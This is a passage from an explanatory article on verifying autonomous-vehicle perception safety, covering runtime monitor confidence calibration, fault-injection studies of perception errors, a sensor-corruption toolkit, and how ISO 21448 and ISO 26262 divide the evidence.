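provided the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. With x = 0.95 and errors of at most 0.05, this guarantees a probability of only 0.81.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems. One is a car that has to swing back and forth to climb a steep hill, and the other is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In both, one monitor estimated whether the system was in a state covered by the proof, and the other tested whether recent measurements fitted the model of its motion and sensors. The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety. The gap is the average difference between the confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes:

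| Confidence used | Car: AUROC | Car: gap | Underwater vehicle: AUROC | Underwater vehicle: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 29 points | 0.80 | 11 points |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 24 points | 0.66 | 24 points |
| Product | 0.78 | 13 points | 0.82 | 11 points |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 13 points | 0.83 | 8 points |

The product was clearly better than either monitor for the car, but hardly better than the first monitor for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression can learn how the two monitors' outputs relate, but it needs recordings of the two running together.

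In its worst confidence range, the product was still 18 percentage points too high on both systems. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. The researchers suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. Neither system used a neural network for perception, so the results do not show how well anyone could calibrate a monitor for missed pedestrians.

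### Testing the premises with injected faults

Joint failures are too rare for developers to wait for them on the road. With fault injection, developers deliberately create errors in simulation or recorded data, so they know exactly when perception is wrong. They can inject an error into the object list to see how it affects the car's behavior, or into the sensor data to test whether a check detects it.

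Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, used the first approach. Their simulated car had to cross a street on which five other cars had right of way. Between perception and planning, software altered what the car had perceived. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without injected errors |
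|---|---|
| One real car deleted | 5.2 |
| All cars in a blind region deleted | 4.9 |
| Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| A phantom car added | 2.2 |
| Data delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 s | 1.8 |
| Distances too long or too short by a random percentage | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The averages combine very different effects. A delay of 0.29 s had no clear effect, while 0.58 s tripled the odds. Rotating the positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but no rotation to the left had a clear effect. These results come from one intersection and a simple planner, so the errors could rank differently elsewhere.

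Nascimento and colleagues also report that injected errors reduced the smallest distance to another car, but this result is doubtful. In about half the injection runs, the software decided once, at the start, whether to apply a permanent error. The probability ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so most of these runs contained no error. Yet their average smallest distance was 1.73 m below the 8.62 m in the other set. To explain the difference alone, the errors would have had to reduce the distance by about 9.5 m in the runs that contained them, which is more than the full 8.62 m. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

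The collision results are more plausible, because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of an error. The odds showed no clear change at error probabilities of 1% and 5%, but were 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. These results probably understate the effect of an error that is always present.

The study can help designers decide which errors their assumption must exclude, but it did not include a monitor. To test a check, developers have to inject errors before the check runs and count how many it catches. If it catches all of 29 independent errors of one type, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such errors. Each premise needs its own test:

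- **Coverage:** hide an object from one sensor, then from both.
- **Correct relation:** shift a clock, a camera angle or a lane on the map.
- **Cap on simultaneous faults:** apply the same condition to all sensors at once.

Possenti and colleagues provide an open-source toolkit for damaging recorded sensor data. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars), most with four levels of severity. It labels every damaged frame with the type of fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity, so developers can compare a check's results with known faults.

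One routine delivers camera or lidar frames 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames late. At ten frames a second, four frames is 0.4 s. Delaying only the lidar by this much should make the comparison with the camera fail. Delaying both by 0.4 s reproduces the shared computer delay, and the check should pass even though both distances are wrong by 6 m.

The toolkit handles each sensor separately and applies at most one fault to a frame. Its "synergistic" faults combine causes such as a cracked lens and condensation, but to test a common cause, developers still have to schedule it for the same frames in every sensor's data and match its strength across sensors. Most severity levels are rough settings, so "severe" fog for the camera may not match "severe" fog for the lidar.

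A physical quantity such as visibility can link the lidar and camera data. The lidar routine multiplies the strength of each return by exp(−2σr), where r is the distance and σ is 3.912 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 200 m, a return from a pedestrian at 40 m keeps 21% of its strength. Developers would then need to adjust the contrast of the camera images to match that visibility.

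Fault injection can measure what share of each kind of error a check catches, but not how often those errors occur on the road. The 1% and the 30% in the earlier calculation therefore have to come from real driving.

### The argument under ISO 21448

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) provides a general framework for a safety argument and guidance on design, verification and validation, and on what manufacturers should do while the vehicles are in use. A natural reading is that a high pass rate on a consistency check is not enough, and that the argument must also include evidence for the premises.

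ISO 21448 excludes faults that the ISO 26262 series covers, so evidence on common causes is split between the two standards. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and environmental interference to ISO 21448. Fog that blinds both camera and lidar therefore falls under ISO 21448, while a faulty computer that delays both falls under ISO 26262. Either problem can make both channels wrong at once, so a designer who assumes that at least one is right needs evidence under both standards.

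The guidance on vehicles in use matters because an assumption can become false after release, for example when a software update sends two channels through the same program. Manufacturers can look for this by recording every object that both channels missed at first and detected later. A rise in such cases would show that the channels are failing together more often, even if the share of passed checks has not changed.
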